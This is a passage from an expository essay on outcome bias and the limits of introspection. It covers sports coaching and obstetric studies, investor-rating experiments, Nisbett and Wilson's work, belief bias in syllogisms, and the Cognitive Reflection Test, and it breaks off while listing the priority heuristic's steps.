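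The principle therefore supports paying by results when the employer can't see the work, but counts against paying for the part of a result that is known to be luck. If she can see the work, she can pay for that instead, so that luck doesn't affect the pay.

Paying someone according to results doesn't prove that anybody has misjudged the person's decisions. In Holmstrom's model, the employer designs the contract so that the employee will work. She can predict that he does, so she isn't using the results to find out. When results are poor and she withholds the bonus, she may know that he was unlucky, but if he had expected to be paid anyway, he would have had no reason to work.

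### When the best result is a bad sign

In the example with the advisers, more success always makes it more likely that the adviser is careful. That can stop being true when results differ in size. Suppose careful advisers earn their clients 8% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points, while reckless advisers earn 4% on average, with a standard deviation of 15. If returns are normally distributed and the two kinds of adviser are equally common, an adviser who earns 10% has about a 75% chance of being careful. The chance falls to about 23% for one who earns 20%, and to less than 0.1% for one who earns 30%, because careful advisers almost never do that well.

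Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, argue that this kind of reversal can be expected when performance is noisy and early success makes later success more likely. In a game of many rounds, the players who finish at the very top were often lucky early on or took large risks that paid off, while the most skilled players tend to finish just below them. Denrell and Liu advise people to learn from this second group. How far the advice applies depends on the field. It doesn't justify hiring the second-fastest sprinter over the fastest, because luck plays little part in a sprint and a runner can't gain much by taking risks.

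It is easy to gamble when making forecasts. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) uses a formal model to show that someone who correctly predicts an extreme event, such as a huge hit, may be a poor forecaster. For example, someone who expects every new gadget to be a huge hit will be right about the one that is and wrong about the rest.

Repeatedly selecting people on their results does not necessarily leave a company with the most skilled, even though luck tends to run out. *When More Selection is Worse*, by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, describes a model in which the average skill of the survivors rises at first and eventually falls. This happens even though each performance in the model is simply skill plus noise, and the less skilled take no greater risks than anyone else. The model shows that this can happen, but not how often it does in real companies.

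### Coaches after a one-point game

To test whether people outside the laboratory learn too much from luck, researchers need cases where a good and a bad result carry almost the same information. Very close games are a good source, because a basketball team that wins by a point has played about as well as one that loses by a point.

Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, set out what a coach ought to learn from a game. He has two possible plans, and doesn't know which suits his team better. The better plan produces an average winning margin of h points and the worse plan an average of l, and with either plan the margin varies by chance with a standard deviation of σ. If he tries one plan and the margin is m, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that he picked the better plan by

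exp[(h − l)(2m − h − l) / 2σ²]

leaving aside the chance that the better plan changes from week to week. Only the margin appears in this expression. Whether the team won makes no difference beyond that. With made-up values of 4 points for h − l and 12 points for σ, the coach's odds should be only about 6% higher after a one-point win than after a one-point loss.

Lefgren and colleagues add outcome bias to the model. The biased coach multiplies his odds by an extra factor when he wins and divides them by it when he loses, even though the margin already contained that information. As the margin gets worse, an unbiased coach gradually loses confidence, but a biased coach's confidence drops suddenly when a win turns into a loss. The researchers therefore looked for a jump at that point.

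The first data came from 5,661 American football games over 25 seasons. A coach's strategy was measured as his team's mix of passes and runs. Teams stuck to their mix more than twice as closely after a win as after a loss, and the difference persisted in games decided by a narrow margin. Coaches also changed the offence's strategy after losses that were the defence's fault.

The published version of *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* examines changes to starting line-ups in professional basketball. Price describes the results in *The Blame Game*, in Behavioral Scientist. In more than 20,000 NBA games, coaches were 17% more likely to change their starters after a close loss than after a close win, and the jump came exactly between losing by one point and winning by one. The narrow winners and narrow losers had won almost the same share of their previous five games, and they also won almost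 the same share of their next five.

The coaches could have learned a little from the margin, but that would make their decisions change gradually with the margin, not jump. Free throws make learning an even less likely explanation. A team takes these unguarded shots after certain fouls, and the other team's coach can do almost nothing about whether they go in. On 24 February 2010 the Detroit Pistons made 10 of 22 free throws, while the Los Angeles Clippers made 22 of 24. Price puts the swing from luck at 10 points, and Detroit lost by six. When opponents make 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, coaches are about half a percentage point more likely to change their own starters for the next game.

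Price reports that no team's opponents keep missing free throws, as some would if coaches told their players to foul bad shooters. Free-throw luck also has almost no correlation with the point spread that bookmakers set before the game, so betting markets don't predict it. The free-throw result is the study's best evidence that coaches respond to luck, although the response is small, at half a percentage point.

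The size of the main effect is less clear than its existence. BYU's *"Moral victories" might spare you from losing again* reports that coaches changed the line-up after a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses, which would be an increase of about a third, not 17%. Perhaps the two accounts define a narrow game differently. BYU also reports an estimate from the economists' model that the hasty changes led to about one extra loss per team each season.

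In *Replication*, Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023) also found the same jump in the NBA, as well as outcome bias in the top women's professional league, college basketball and the National Football League. They call the effect credible and robust, though the published version adds that it has weakened over time in some instances.

The line-ups can't show whether the coach or his employers are biased. Price begins his article with Earl Watson, whom the Phoenix Suns fired after losing the first three games of a season. Lefgren and Platt had found separately that football teams fire and keep coaches partly because of results the coach couldn't control. A coach who knows this might replace a starter after a narrow loss just so his employers see him doing something. In that case his employers have the outcome bias, and he hasn't misjudged his starters.

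Lefgren and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Ratner and Herbst that avoids this difficulty, because the participants were students with no employer to please. They chose between two investments, one of which had a clearly higher expected return, and most chose that one. Among those who did, 23% of the students who got a bad return switched to the worse investment for the next round, compared with 2% of those who got a good return.

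### Shots that hit the post

When a footballer's shot hits the goalpost, a tiny difference in angle decides whether the ball goes in. In *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, Gauriot and Page (2019) compared shots that hit the woodwork and went in with shots from a similar part of the pitch that hit it and stayed out. They write in The Conversation's *Skill vs luck* that they had more than 13,000 shots that hit a post, 10,679 of which did not produce a goal.

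The lucky scorers got significantly more playing time in the next match, and higher ratings from journalists and fans. Page said in an announcement from his employer, the University of Technology Sydney (2019), that average performance did not differ significantly between the players who scored and those who didn't. The goal helped a player most when it was critical to the match result, and when he was up and coming rather than established.

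The ratings are weaker evidence than playing time. A fan who rates a scorer higher may be judging what the player contributed to that match, and a goal is a contribution even if it was lucky. But a manager choosing a team for the next match should care about how well each player will play in it.

A manager can learn about a player from a goal off the post only if players who score this way are better than players who hit the post and miss. They could be slightly better, since a ball that goes in must have struck the post at a slightly better angle. But the shots came from similar positions and the players' performance didn't differ significantly, so there can't be much to learn. The effect was larger for newer players, as we would expect if managers believed the goal was real evidence, because they know less about those players. The managers seem to have updated sensibly on a goal that was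 nearly worthless as evidence.

Gauriot and Page describe the result as a violation of the informativeness principle. A club that wants its strikers to try hard has good reason to reward goals. But if the club can see that the ball went in off the post, it knows more about how much luck was involved, and on Holmstrom's argument it should use that information.

### The delivery after a complication

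Manasvini Singh, a health economist, studied how doctors choose between vaginal and caesarean delivery, using records of more than 86,000 deliveries over 21 years at two academic hospitals. She reports in The Conversation's *People use mental shortcuts to make difficult decisions* that doctors were more likely to switch methods for the next patient if the last one had complications. A haemorrhage during a vaginal birth, for instance, made a caesarean more likely for the next woman, even if nothing about her case called for one.

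Patient Safety Solutions explains that Singh compares this to a rule called win-stay/lose-shift, under which people repeat whatever worked last time and drop whatever didn't. The rule works for a client who knows nothing about her adviser and can replace him for free with another drawn at random. He is 56% likely to be careful after one success and 25% likely after one failure, compared with 50% for a new adviser. The rule goes wrong when she has a long record to weigh against the latest result. If the adviser had succeeded ten times before he failed, he would still be about 80% likely to be careful, and she should keep him.

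Suppose an experienced obstetrician has attended 1,000 vaginal births and seen complications in 50 of them. One more complication raises her estimate of the risk from 5.0% to about 5.1%. She could reasonably learn more from it if it exposed a fault in her technique, or if she were new to the job. But neither would be a reason to switch methods for whichever patient happens to come next.

Bad conditions on the ward could also affect two deliveries in a row. A short-staffed night might cause a complication at ten o'clock and a caesarean at midnight. Staffing doesn't easily explain why doctors switched in both directions, though, since a difficult night would presumably push them towards the same method each time. Fear may explain it better than learning or staffing, but hospital records contain little about what a doctor felt. AAAS's *If doctors use heuristics to guide delivery decisions* describes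 the effects on patients' health as small but suboptimal.

### Investing for somebody else

In the sports and delivery-room studies, it is hard to know exactly what the decision maker knew. Three experiments published in 2023 addressed this by having students make risky choices for other students. Each participant first chose between a low-risk and a high-risk gamble with the same average payoff. Half then became clients and half became investors. In each of twelve rounds, an investor learned which level of risk a new client had preferred and chose a low-risk or high-risk gamble for that client. The client saw how it paid off and rated the investor from 1 to 7.

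In the first experiment, which had 214 participants, the clients also saw which gamble the investor had chosen, and the ratings had no effect on anyone's pay. Clients gave an average rating of 5.17 when the investor had respected their preference and 4.02 when he hadn't. They gave an average of 5.63 when the payoff was above average and 3.91 when it was below. The payoff therefore affected the ratings more than the choice did, although the investor had no control over the payoff. Even so, investors followed their clients' preferences more often when they expected a rating (75.7% of the time) than in a group with no ratings (66.7%).

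The second experiment, with 144 participants, paid investors according to their ratings. Of the twelve investors in a session, the one with the best average rating earned the equivalent of €20, and the bottom four earned nothing. Clients now rated investors who had respected their preferences (4.72) only slightly higher than investors who hadn't (4.34), but they still rated investors much higher after good payoffs (5.47) than after bad ones (3.69).

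Some of the groups also saw a ranking of all the clients' payoffs in each round. Comparing an investor with his peers can help filter out luck when the same market affects everybody, as with the advisers' good and bad years. Here each gamble was independent, so the other clients' payoffs were no evidence about the investor. The clients' ratings still became more extreme, averaging 5.69 after a good payoff and 3.05 after a bad one.

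The investors also changed their behavior. They chose the level of risk that their client preferred 76.1% of the time without the ranking, but only 56.5% of the time with it. The drop was steepest when an investor's own taste for risk differed from the client's, falling from 70.2% to 38.6%. Part of the drop came from what investors learned from their ratings. They were more likely to respect a client's preference if previous ratings had rewarded them for it, and by rating payoffs, the clients had taught them that these preferences didn't matter much.

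The rest of the drop may have a different cause, because the investors also saw the ranking and may have started gambling to reach the top. The harm to clients was also limited, because both gambles paid the same on average. A client whose wishes the investor ignored had more or less risk than she wanted, but the same expected payoff. And since the instructions said only that 1 was the worst rating and 7 the best, some clients may have been reporting how pleased they were. Once the ratings affected pay, others may have wanted to share their good fortune. Neither would be a mistake about the quality of the decision, but the investor would still learn that good results earn better ratings.

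The third experiment hid the investor's choice, so clients could judge only by the payoff. Judging by results is supposed to be reasonable in this situation, but reasonable ratings would not simply have risen with the payoff. The low-risk gamble usually paid close to the average, while the high-risk gamble more often paid a lot or very little. A client who wanted low risk should therefore have been suspicious of a very high payoff and given her best ratings for a middling one. A client who wanted high risk should have done the reverse.

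Among the 143 participants, both sorts of client gave almost the same pattern of ratings, which rose with the payoff. In the groups without a ranking, the average rating was 2.47 for low payoffs, 4.58 for middling ones and 5.72 for high ones. A cautious client who received a windfall had good evidence that her investor had ignored her instructions, yet she typically gave him one of his best marks. This time, the ranking did not reliably change how often investors followed their clients' preferences. Because their choices were hidden, investors could not tell whether a poor mark was for the gamble they had picked or for how it had paid.

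## Why conclusions are easier to see than the thinking behind them

The clients in the last of these experiments had some excuse for judging by the payoff, because they couldn't see how their investors had chosen. But psychologists have argued for half a century about how far even an investor can look back and say why he took a gamble, though most people assume he can.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, claimed that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes, the ones involved in judging, choosing and solving problems. People know the product, such as a preference or a solution, but not how they arrived at it. The psychologist George Miller had already written that "the result of thinking, not the process of thinking" appears in consciousness. His example was a mother's maiden name, which most people can recall at once without being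 able to say how. An acquaintance of Nisbett and Wilson thought he could say how, because he had first remembered his uncle's surname, which was the same, but this doesn't explain how he remembered his uncle's surname.

Few people mind not knowing how their memory works. Nisbett and Wilson's claim was more surprising because it covered questions people answer fluently, such as why they took a job or like a friend.

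### Cords, detergent and stockings

In a 1931 experiment, Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. People easily found some solutions, such as lengthening a cord, and each time Maier asked for a different one. Few discovered on their own that they could tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When somebody had been stuck for several minutes, Maier, who was wandering around the room, casually set a cord in motion. People then typically thought of the pendulum solution within 45 seconds. When Maier asked how they had got the idea, one said, "It just dawned on me," and a psychology professor described an image of monkeys swinging from trees.

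When Maier pressed them, slightly under a third mentioned the moving cord. Even they may not have been remembering its effect. Maier had another cue, twirling a weight on a cord, which sounds like a good hint because the solution also needs a weight on a cord, but he had found that it didn't help. Some people saw this cue before the moving cord, and all of them said that the twirling weight had helped and the moving cord had not.

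In one of several small studies of their own, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", and later name a detergent. Pairs like this doubled how often students gave the intended answer, such as Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

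Many of these students may have been right. If 10% would have given the answer anyway, then about half of those who gave it after learning the pairs would have done so without them, and "my mother uses Tide" could be their full explanation. The experimenters got a stronger result when they asked directly about the pairs. About a third of the students then said that the words had probably affected them. Nisbett and Wilson divided the number who reported an influence by their estimate of the number who had really been influenced. For the eight target words, the ratio ranged from 0 to 244%. Nobody reported an influence from some pairs, while for others far more people reported one than had probably been influenced.

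In the best-known study, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and when asked whether it might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some may have denied it to avoid looking silly.

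People also reported being influenced by things that had no effect. In another study, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. This made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the scene's impact.

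Nisbett and Wilson openly chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their studies can't show how often people are wrong about themselves in ordinary life. Even in these situations, most of the influences they expected to work had no effect.

### Where the explanations come from

Nisbett and Wilson propose that when people can't observe the process behind a response, they can still explain it fluently because they consult a theory about what usually causes that sort of response. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then quickly checked that his worst enemies weren't in the room. Some of these theories are explicit rules, such as stopping at a red light. Others come from the culture or from a person's own experience, and sometimes people just pick a cause that resembles the effect.

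Such theories are often true, so people's reports about themselves are often true too. But anyone with the same theories should be able to guess the reasons just as well without having been there.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The files differed in five ways, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether her academic record was superb, and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her, and then said how each of these facts had affected their ratings. A separate group of observers, who never saw a file, guessed how each fact would affect such ratings.

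The readers' reports of what affected their ratings of the applicant's intelligence were very accurate, with a correlation of 0.94 between the reported and actual effects. The observers' correlation was 0.98. The readers were much less accurate about their other ratings, with correlations of −0.31 for how much they liked her, 0.14 for how sympathetic they thought she was, and 0.11 for how flexible. The observers were about as inaccurate on these three.

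Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a correct report shows that someone has observed their own thinking only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. The drunk driver who says he had eaten and the road was empty would fail this test if his friends, who know nothing about his evening, would have guessed the same reasons.

### What counts as a process

In a 1978 reply, Smith and Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report, and had stated their thesis in a way that no evidence could refute. For example, Nisbett and Wilson accept that the professor pictured the monkeys and that the image may have helped him, but they class it as an intermediate result, not as part of the process. If every step that a person can report is classed as a result, nobody could ever count as reporting a process.

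Smith and Miller also argued that several of the studies used the wrong statistical tests. They reanalysed the data on the job applicant and found clear evidence that the readers did have access to their own thinking. The original correlations are hard to trust, partly because each compares averages for five facts about the applicant and so rests on only five points. Averages can also hide what individuals know. Suppose the spilled coffee made half the readers like the applicant more and half like her less, by the same amount, and they all reported this correctly. Each reader would know something about herself that no observer could guess, but the average effect and the average report would both be zero, so an observer who guessed "no effect" would look just as well informed.

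The between-participants design suits studies of outcome bias but is awkward here. No reader saw the file both with and without the coffee, so neither she nor the experimenter could observe how the coffee affected her rating. In *Self-reports on mental processes*, Nihm mocked the idea that people who fail to name the variable an experimenter manipulated must not understand their own behavior.

A recent article on the stockings, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that sceptics have confused a mental process with its causes. A shopper might know that she felt each pair in turn and chose the last because it seemed the softest, without knowing that it seemed the softest because it came last. This distinction narrows Nisbett and Wilson's thesis, but the shopper still can't correct for an influence she doesn't know about.

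### Thinking aloud

Smith and Miller recommended asking when people have access to their thinking, instead of whether they do. Ericsson and Simon (1980) answered in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people can report what they were attending to, provided that it is still in memory. If they never attended to something, they can't remember it and can only guess when asked about it. On this view, the shoppers gave bad answers because the interviewers asked them about something they had never thought about.

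The most reliable method is therefore to have people think aloud while they work. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 in her head might say "six fours are twenty-four, carry the two". These words are already in her mind, so she only has to speak them. Someone picturing a swinging cord has to put the picture into words, which takes some effort but adds no new thoughts. Ericsson and Simon argue that neither kind of report should alter the course of a person's thinking. A report can alter it when the experimenter asks for something the person wouldn't otherwise attend to, such as her motives, because she then has to work out an answer.

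The form of the question matters too. If an experimenter asks someone who has solved a puzzle whether she used subgoals, she could say yes without remembering anything. But if she immediately names two subgoals that fit both the puzzle and her moves, that is hard to explain unless she remembers them. Broad questions such as "How did you do these tasks?" are riskier, especially after a long series of trials, because people forget the individual trials. With practice, the steps also become automatic and people stop noticing them, which may be why experts sometimes struggle to teach what they do well.

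Reports people give after a task are less reliable than what they say while thinking aloud during it. Later tests found that people forgot or invented a good deal in these reports, even in simple laboratory tasks. Such reports need to be checked against some other record of what the person did, and the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer needs the same kind of check.

Other experiments fit the idea that people's access to their own thinking depends on attention. In *When Can We Introspect Accurately About Mental Processes?*, Kellogg studied people learning new concepts. Their introspective reports were accurate when the task had led them to test hypotheses deliberately, but inaccurate when they had learned by automatically registering how often things occurred. In *Limits on Introspection*, people did a simple task and estimated after each trial how long they had taken.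 Their estimates closely tracked the real times when they did one task alone, but left out the delay when two tasks overlapped and one held up the other.

### How accurately people report their choices

Thinking aloud works best for problems with definite steps. But when people choose a home, they weigh many considerations at once and may not put any of them into words. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) measured how well people know how they make such choices.

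Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent, described in a table by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards they reported how much weight they had given each attribute and whether they had used any of three shortcuts, such as deciding by a single attribute. The researchers fitted models to each person's choices to estimate the weights and shortcuts they had actually used. Only 40% of participants added up graded weights. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone does, so they may have marked some accurate reports as wrong.

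The average participant's reported and estimated weights had a correlation of 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a third study of choices between real films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, so they only had to name it. Without them, the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. Participants described their overall method less accurately. Between 35% and 47% reported all three shortcuts correctly, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

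Morris and colleagues then ran a harder version of Nisbett and Wilson's test. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and earned a bonus for accurately describing how that person had made them. The observers reached an average correlation of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the participants themselves, who received no bonus for accuracy.

The participants may have been more accurate than the observers because they knew themselves well, without observing their thinking. A woman who has always hated small flats can say that size mattered to her without recalling any of her choices. Morris and colleagues don't claim to have ruled this out, but they think it is unlikely to be the full explanation, partly because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate.

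The results surprised experts. Morris and colleagues described the first two studies to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. The highest prediction was 0.80, made by only three of them. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32.

However, the task made introspection easier than it often is, because the instructions told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing and the table listed every attribute that could matter. Nothing similar prompted the shoppers to consider an item's position. People could be good at reporting the considerations they weigh and still miss influences they would never regard as considerations.

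In a second project, *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025) tested influences of that sort. They gave 727 people tasks designed to induce eleven well-known biases, including anchoring, and asked whether and how each bias had affected them. People's answers correlated with the actual influence at 0.3 to 0.45. This is much better than chance, and many individuals were almost perfectly aware. But even a correlation of 0.45 means that the answers account for only about a fifth of the variation in how strongly the biases affected people. Baron and Hershey's students, four of whom wrongly believed that they had ignored the outcome, were probably not unusual.

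Together, these studies make Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion look too pessimistic about deliberate choices. It holds up better for influences that people have no reason to suspect.

### Judging an argument by its conclusion

Even when people can read the steps of someone else's reasoning, the conclusion affects how they judge those steps. Psychologists call this *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument's validity by whether its conclusion is believable.

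An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*, used arguments like these:

- No nutritional things are inexpensive. Some vitamin tablets are inexpensive. Therefore, some vitamin tablets are not nutritional.
- No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.

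The vitamin argument is valid, even though its conclusion sounds odd. If nothing nutritional is cheap, then the cheap tablets can't be nutritional. The cigarette argument is invalid, even though its conclusion is true. If the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes, its premises would still be true but its conclusion would be false. Like the pupil's method of striking out the sixes in 16/64, it reaches a right answer through faulty reasoning.

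The participants had to say whether each conclusion followed from the premises. The table shows how often they said that it did.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid argument** | 89% | 56% |
| **Invalid argument** | 71% | 10% |

Logic clearly made a difference, since people accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones in both columns. But they accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions more often than valid arguments with unbelievable ones. Among participants who thought aloud, those who worked forward from the premises showed less belief bias than those who talked only about the conclusion.

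Researchers disagree about what goes wrong. One possibility is that belief biases the reasoning itself, because people accept a conclusion they like and check the steps only when it looks false. If so, they should be better at telling valid from invalid arguments when the conclusion is unbelievable. The table seems to support this, since the gap between valid and invalid arguments is 46 points for unbelievable conclusions and only 18 for believable ones.

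Alternatively, people may examine every argument equally well but call weaker arguments valid when they already believe the conclusion. Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010) defended this view in *Assessing the Belief Bias Effect With ROCs*, using signal detection theory. Suppose each argument strikes a person as more or less strong, and she says "valid" when its strength passes a threshold. Believing the conclusion lowers her threshold. This raises acceptance rates for both valid and invalid arguments, but not by the same number of percentage points, because a rate already near 90% has little room to rise. The gaps in the table could therefore differ even if people reason equally well in both columns.

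Signal detection theory measures how well people tell the two kinds of argument apart by

d′ = z(valid accepted) − z(invalid accepted)

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. On the 1983 figures, d′ is about 1.43 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.67 for believable ones, which still favours biased reasoning. But the formula assumes that apparent strength varies equally among valid and invalid arguments. If it varied about 1.7 times as much among the valid ones, a shift in the threshold would be enough to produce all four percentages.

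The percentages alone aren't enough to settle the matter, so Dube and colleagues also asked people how confident they were, which helps to estimate the spread. They concluded that believability moved the threshold but did not affect the reasoning. *Characterizing Belief Bias in Syllogistic Reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) pooled 22 studies with 993 participants and also found no general effect of believability on how well people told valid from invalid arguments, although it did find an effect that varied between individuals. Biased responding is therefore the better explanation for people in general, but probably not for everybody.

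Outside the laboratory, it makes sense to be suspicious of an argument whose conclusion is false, because either a premise is false or a step is invalid. The vitamin argument has a false premise, since plenty of nutritious food is cheap. A participant who rejected the argument for that reason would be wrong only about whether the conclusion follows from the premises, which is what she had been asked. A true conclusion is much weaker evidence about an argument, because bad arguments can easily have true conclusions.

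### Knowing that it works and knowing how

People can also mistake knowing what something does for knowing how it does it. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as a zip, a cylinder lock and a flush toilet. After writing the fullest step-by-step explanations they could of how some of these devices work, the participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the original overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

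To check whether the drop only showed that any test makes people more modest, Rozenblit and Keil tested other kinds of knowledge, including the capitals of countries, the plots of films and procedures such as baking biscuits. The illusion was far stronger for explanations than for any of these. People can usually recount a film's plot if they think they can, but when they try to explain how a lock works, they often discover that they don't know part of the mechanism.

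Rozenblit and Keil suggest that people overestimate how well they understand a device partly because they can see its parts. Someone looking into an open toilet cistern can work out much of the mechanism on the spot, and she may think she already knew it. The illusion concerns devices, so it isn't direct evidence about self-knowledge. But while trying to explain a toilet exposes gaps in a person's understanding of it, trying to explain herself may hide gaps in her self-knowledge, because she can so easily find a plausible reason.

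Mistakes about the reason are also harder to discover. Nisbett and Wilson describe an insomniac who blames stress for his poor sleep. He can always find some stress to point to, and if he sleeps well during his most stressful week of the year, he can say the stress must have exhausted him.

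## Why bias research has recorded answers more than methods

If people often misreport their own thinking, psychologists have good reason to record people's answers and set aside their explanations of how they reached them. Many of the best-known experiments on bias do this. Some psychologists complain that the field has taken this too far, and that researchers who study people's neglect of process have neglected it themselves.

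In the standard experiment, researchers choose a problem whose right answer they already know, word it so that a common shortcut leads to a different answer, and count how many people get it wrong. The right answer comes from a norm, a rule of logic, probability or arithmetic that the answer should follow. Evans and his colleagues could mark people wrong for accepting the argument about cigarettes because the argument is logically invalid. Baron and Hershey's norm for the bypass operation was that paired ratings should be equal, though they had no correct value for any single rating.

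Answers are also easy to collect. Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Kühberger and Ranyard (2011), in *The role of process data in the development and testing*, estimate that a questionnaire study with repeated measures might produce a hundred data points per participant. A camera that tracks eye movements produces several hundred every second, which the researcher then has to interpret.

It is harder to judge how well someone pursues a goal than whether a belief is correct. The psychologist Keith Stanovich distinguishes *epistemic rationality*, how well a person's beliefs fit the world, from *instrumental rationality*, acting to get what one most wants with the means one has. Suppose a woman wants to speak good Spanish within a year. If she believes that Lisbon is in Spain, anyone with a map can show that she is wrong. But whether she should choose evening classes, a phone app or a room in Madrid depends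 on her money, her job and how much she minds being laughed at for her mistakes. Researchers would also have to wait a year to see how even one of these choices turned out.

Psychologists do study instrumental rationality, but they often turn it into a problem whose answers they can score. Most people prefer a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. Most also prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so anyone who multiplies the value they place on each prize by its chance should take the 3,000 in both pairs or in neither. A researcher can see the inconsistency in the choices without knowing how people made them.

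### The bat and the ball

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 in total, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

Most people think of 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1, so

x + (x + 1) = 1.10

which makes 2x equal to 0.10 and the ball 5 cents. According to *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity*, the vast majority of educated university students give the wrong answer, perhaps because $1.10 splits so naturally into a dollar and 10 cents.

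The problem is one of three in the original Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. *Hunger Bias or Gut Instinct?* describes two ways of scoring the test, counting the correct answers or counting the tempting ones. Researchers use the score to measure how readily a person overrides a first thought. Inferring this process from people's answers depends on a theory of how they reach them. In the usual theory, as Bago and De Neys (2017) describe it, a fast, automatic process supplies an intuitive answer, and slow deliberation may then correct it. If that is how people solve the problem, anyone who gives the correct answer, "5 cents", has stopped to think.

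Yet everyone who answers 5 cents gets the same mark, however they reached it. One person does the algebra, another tries a few prices, and a third has met the problem in Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. A fourth might see straight away that the extra dollar belongs to the bat and that the two items share the remaining 10 cents equally.

To find out what people think of first, researchers ask them to answer the same problem twice. *Adieu Bias* describes the procedure. Participants see a pattern of four dots in a three-by-three grid and have to remember it while they read a problem and answer it under a deadline, which was three seconds for one type of problem. The deadline and the dots are meant to leave little room for deliberation. Participants then pick the dot pattern from four options and answer the problem again without time pressure.

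Bago and De Neys tested hundreds of people in this way across four experiments. According to The Psychologist, deliberation rarely overruled intuition, and people more often found the logical answer intuitively. *The Smart System 1* (2019) reports seven more studies, which used the bat-and-ball problem itself and again cast doubt on the corrective view. Across studies of this kind, more than half of the people who finished with the correct answer had already given it under time pressure.

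This doesn't mean that intuition is usually right. *Reasoning and cognitive control fast and slow* points out that correct final answers are infrequent. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 20 people in 100 end with the correct answer, 5 cents, that 14 of them gave it at once, and that nobody abandoned a right answer. First thoughts were then wrong 86 times in 100, although 14 of the 20 correct answers were first thoughts. A teacher who wanted more correct answers would learn from the 86 that first thoughts need checking, but a psychologist who assumed all 20 had overcome a bad intuition would be wrong about 14 of them.

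Response times seem to favour the older theory. In *Slower is not always better*, people who got the bat-and-ball problem right took longer than people who said 10 cents. But someone who sees the right answer at once may still spend half a minute checking it, so a slow correct answer may not have started as a wrong one. Not everyone accepts that most correct answers are intuitive. Asking twice also has a limitation, because even the first answer doesn't show how the person reached it.

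Having people solve the problems aloud reveals more of the steps they take. When researchers did this with the Cognitive Reflection Test, 77% of the correct answers began with the correct answer or with a line of thought that led to it. Someone who starts by saying "let the ball be x" is on the right track but is already deliberating, so 77% is the share of correct answers reached without a false start, not the share reached by intuition. The recordings also showed that 39% of the people who gave a tempting wrong answer had reflected on their first response.

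The older theory did better on a test made of verbal trick questions with no mathematics. (If a runner overtakes the person in second place, what place is she in? Many people would wrongly say first.) In *Tell Us What You Really Think*, Byrd and Sirota (2021) found that 69–80% of correct answers involved reflection and that 72–76% of tempting wrong answers did not. Thinking aloud did not significantly change people's scores. By these figures, the score is a fair guide to whether a group reflected, but it will be wrong for about a quarter of individual answers.

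Researchers can learn more about the process from answers alone if they look beyond whether the answers are right or wrong. *Slower is not always better* reports that 259 people said 10 cents and only 15 gave some other wrong answer. This agreement suggests that most people who got it wrong subtracted $1 from $1.10, which is the wrong calculation. If they had estimated the price by feel, their answers would have varied more, with some saying 8 cents and others 15. *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* similarly uses the spread of answers to this problem to argue that "unchecked intuition" is too simple a description.

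### A model that predicted choices

The same difficulty affects theories of how people choose between gambles. Most of these theories assume that people behave as if they worked out each gamble's expected value, with some adjustment to the prizes and the probabilities. Their defenders often say that they describe only what people choose. Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), in *The Priority Heuristic*, wanted to predict the choice and describe the process too. They proposed that people compare two gambles in this order:

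1. Compare the smallest amount that each gamble can pay. If the two differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize, take the gamble with the higher minimum.
2. Otherwise, compare the chances of getting only the minimum. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble with the lower chance.
3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the larger top prize.

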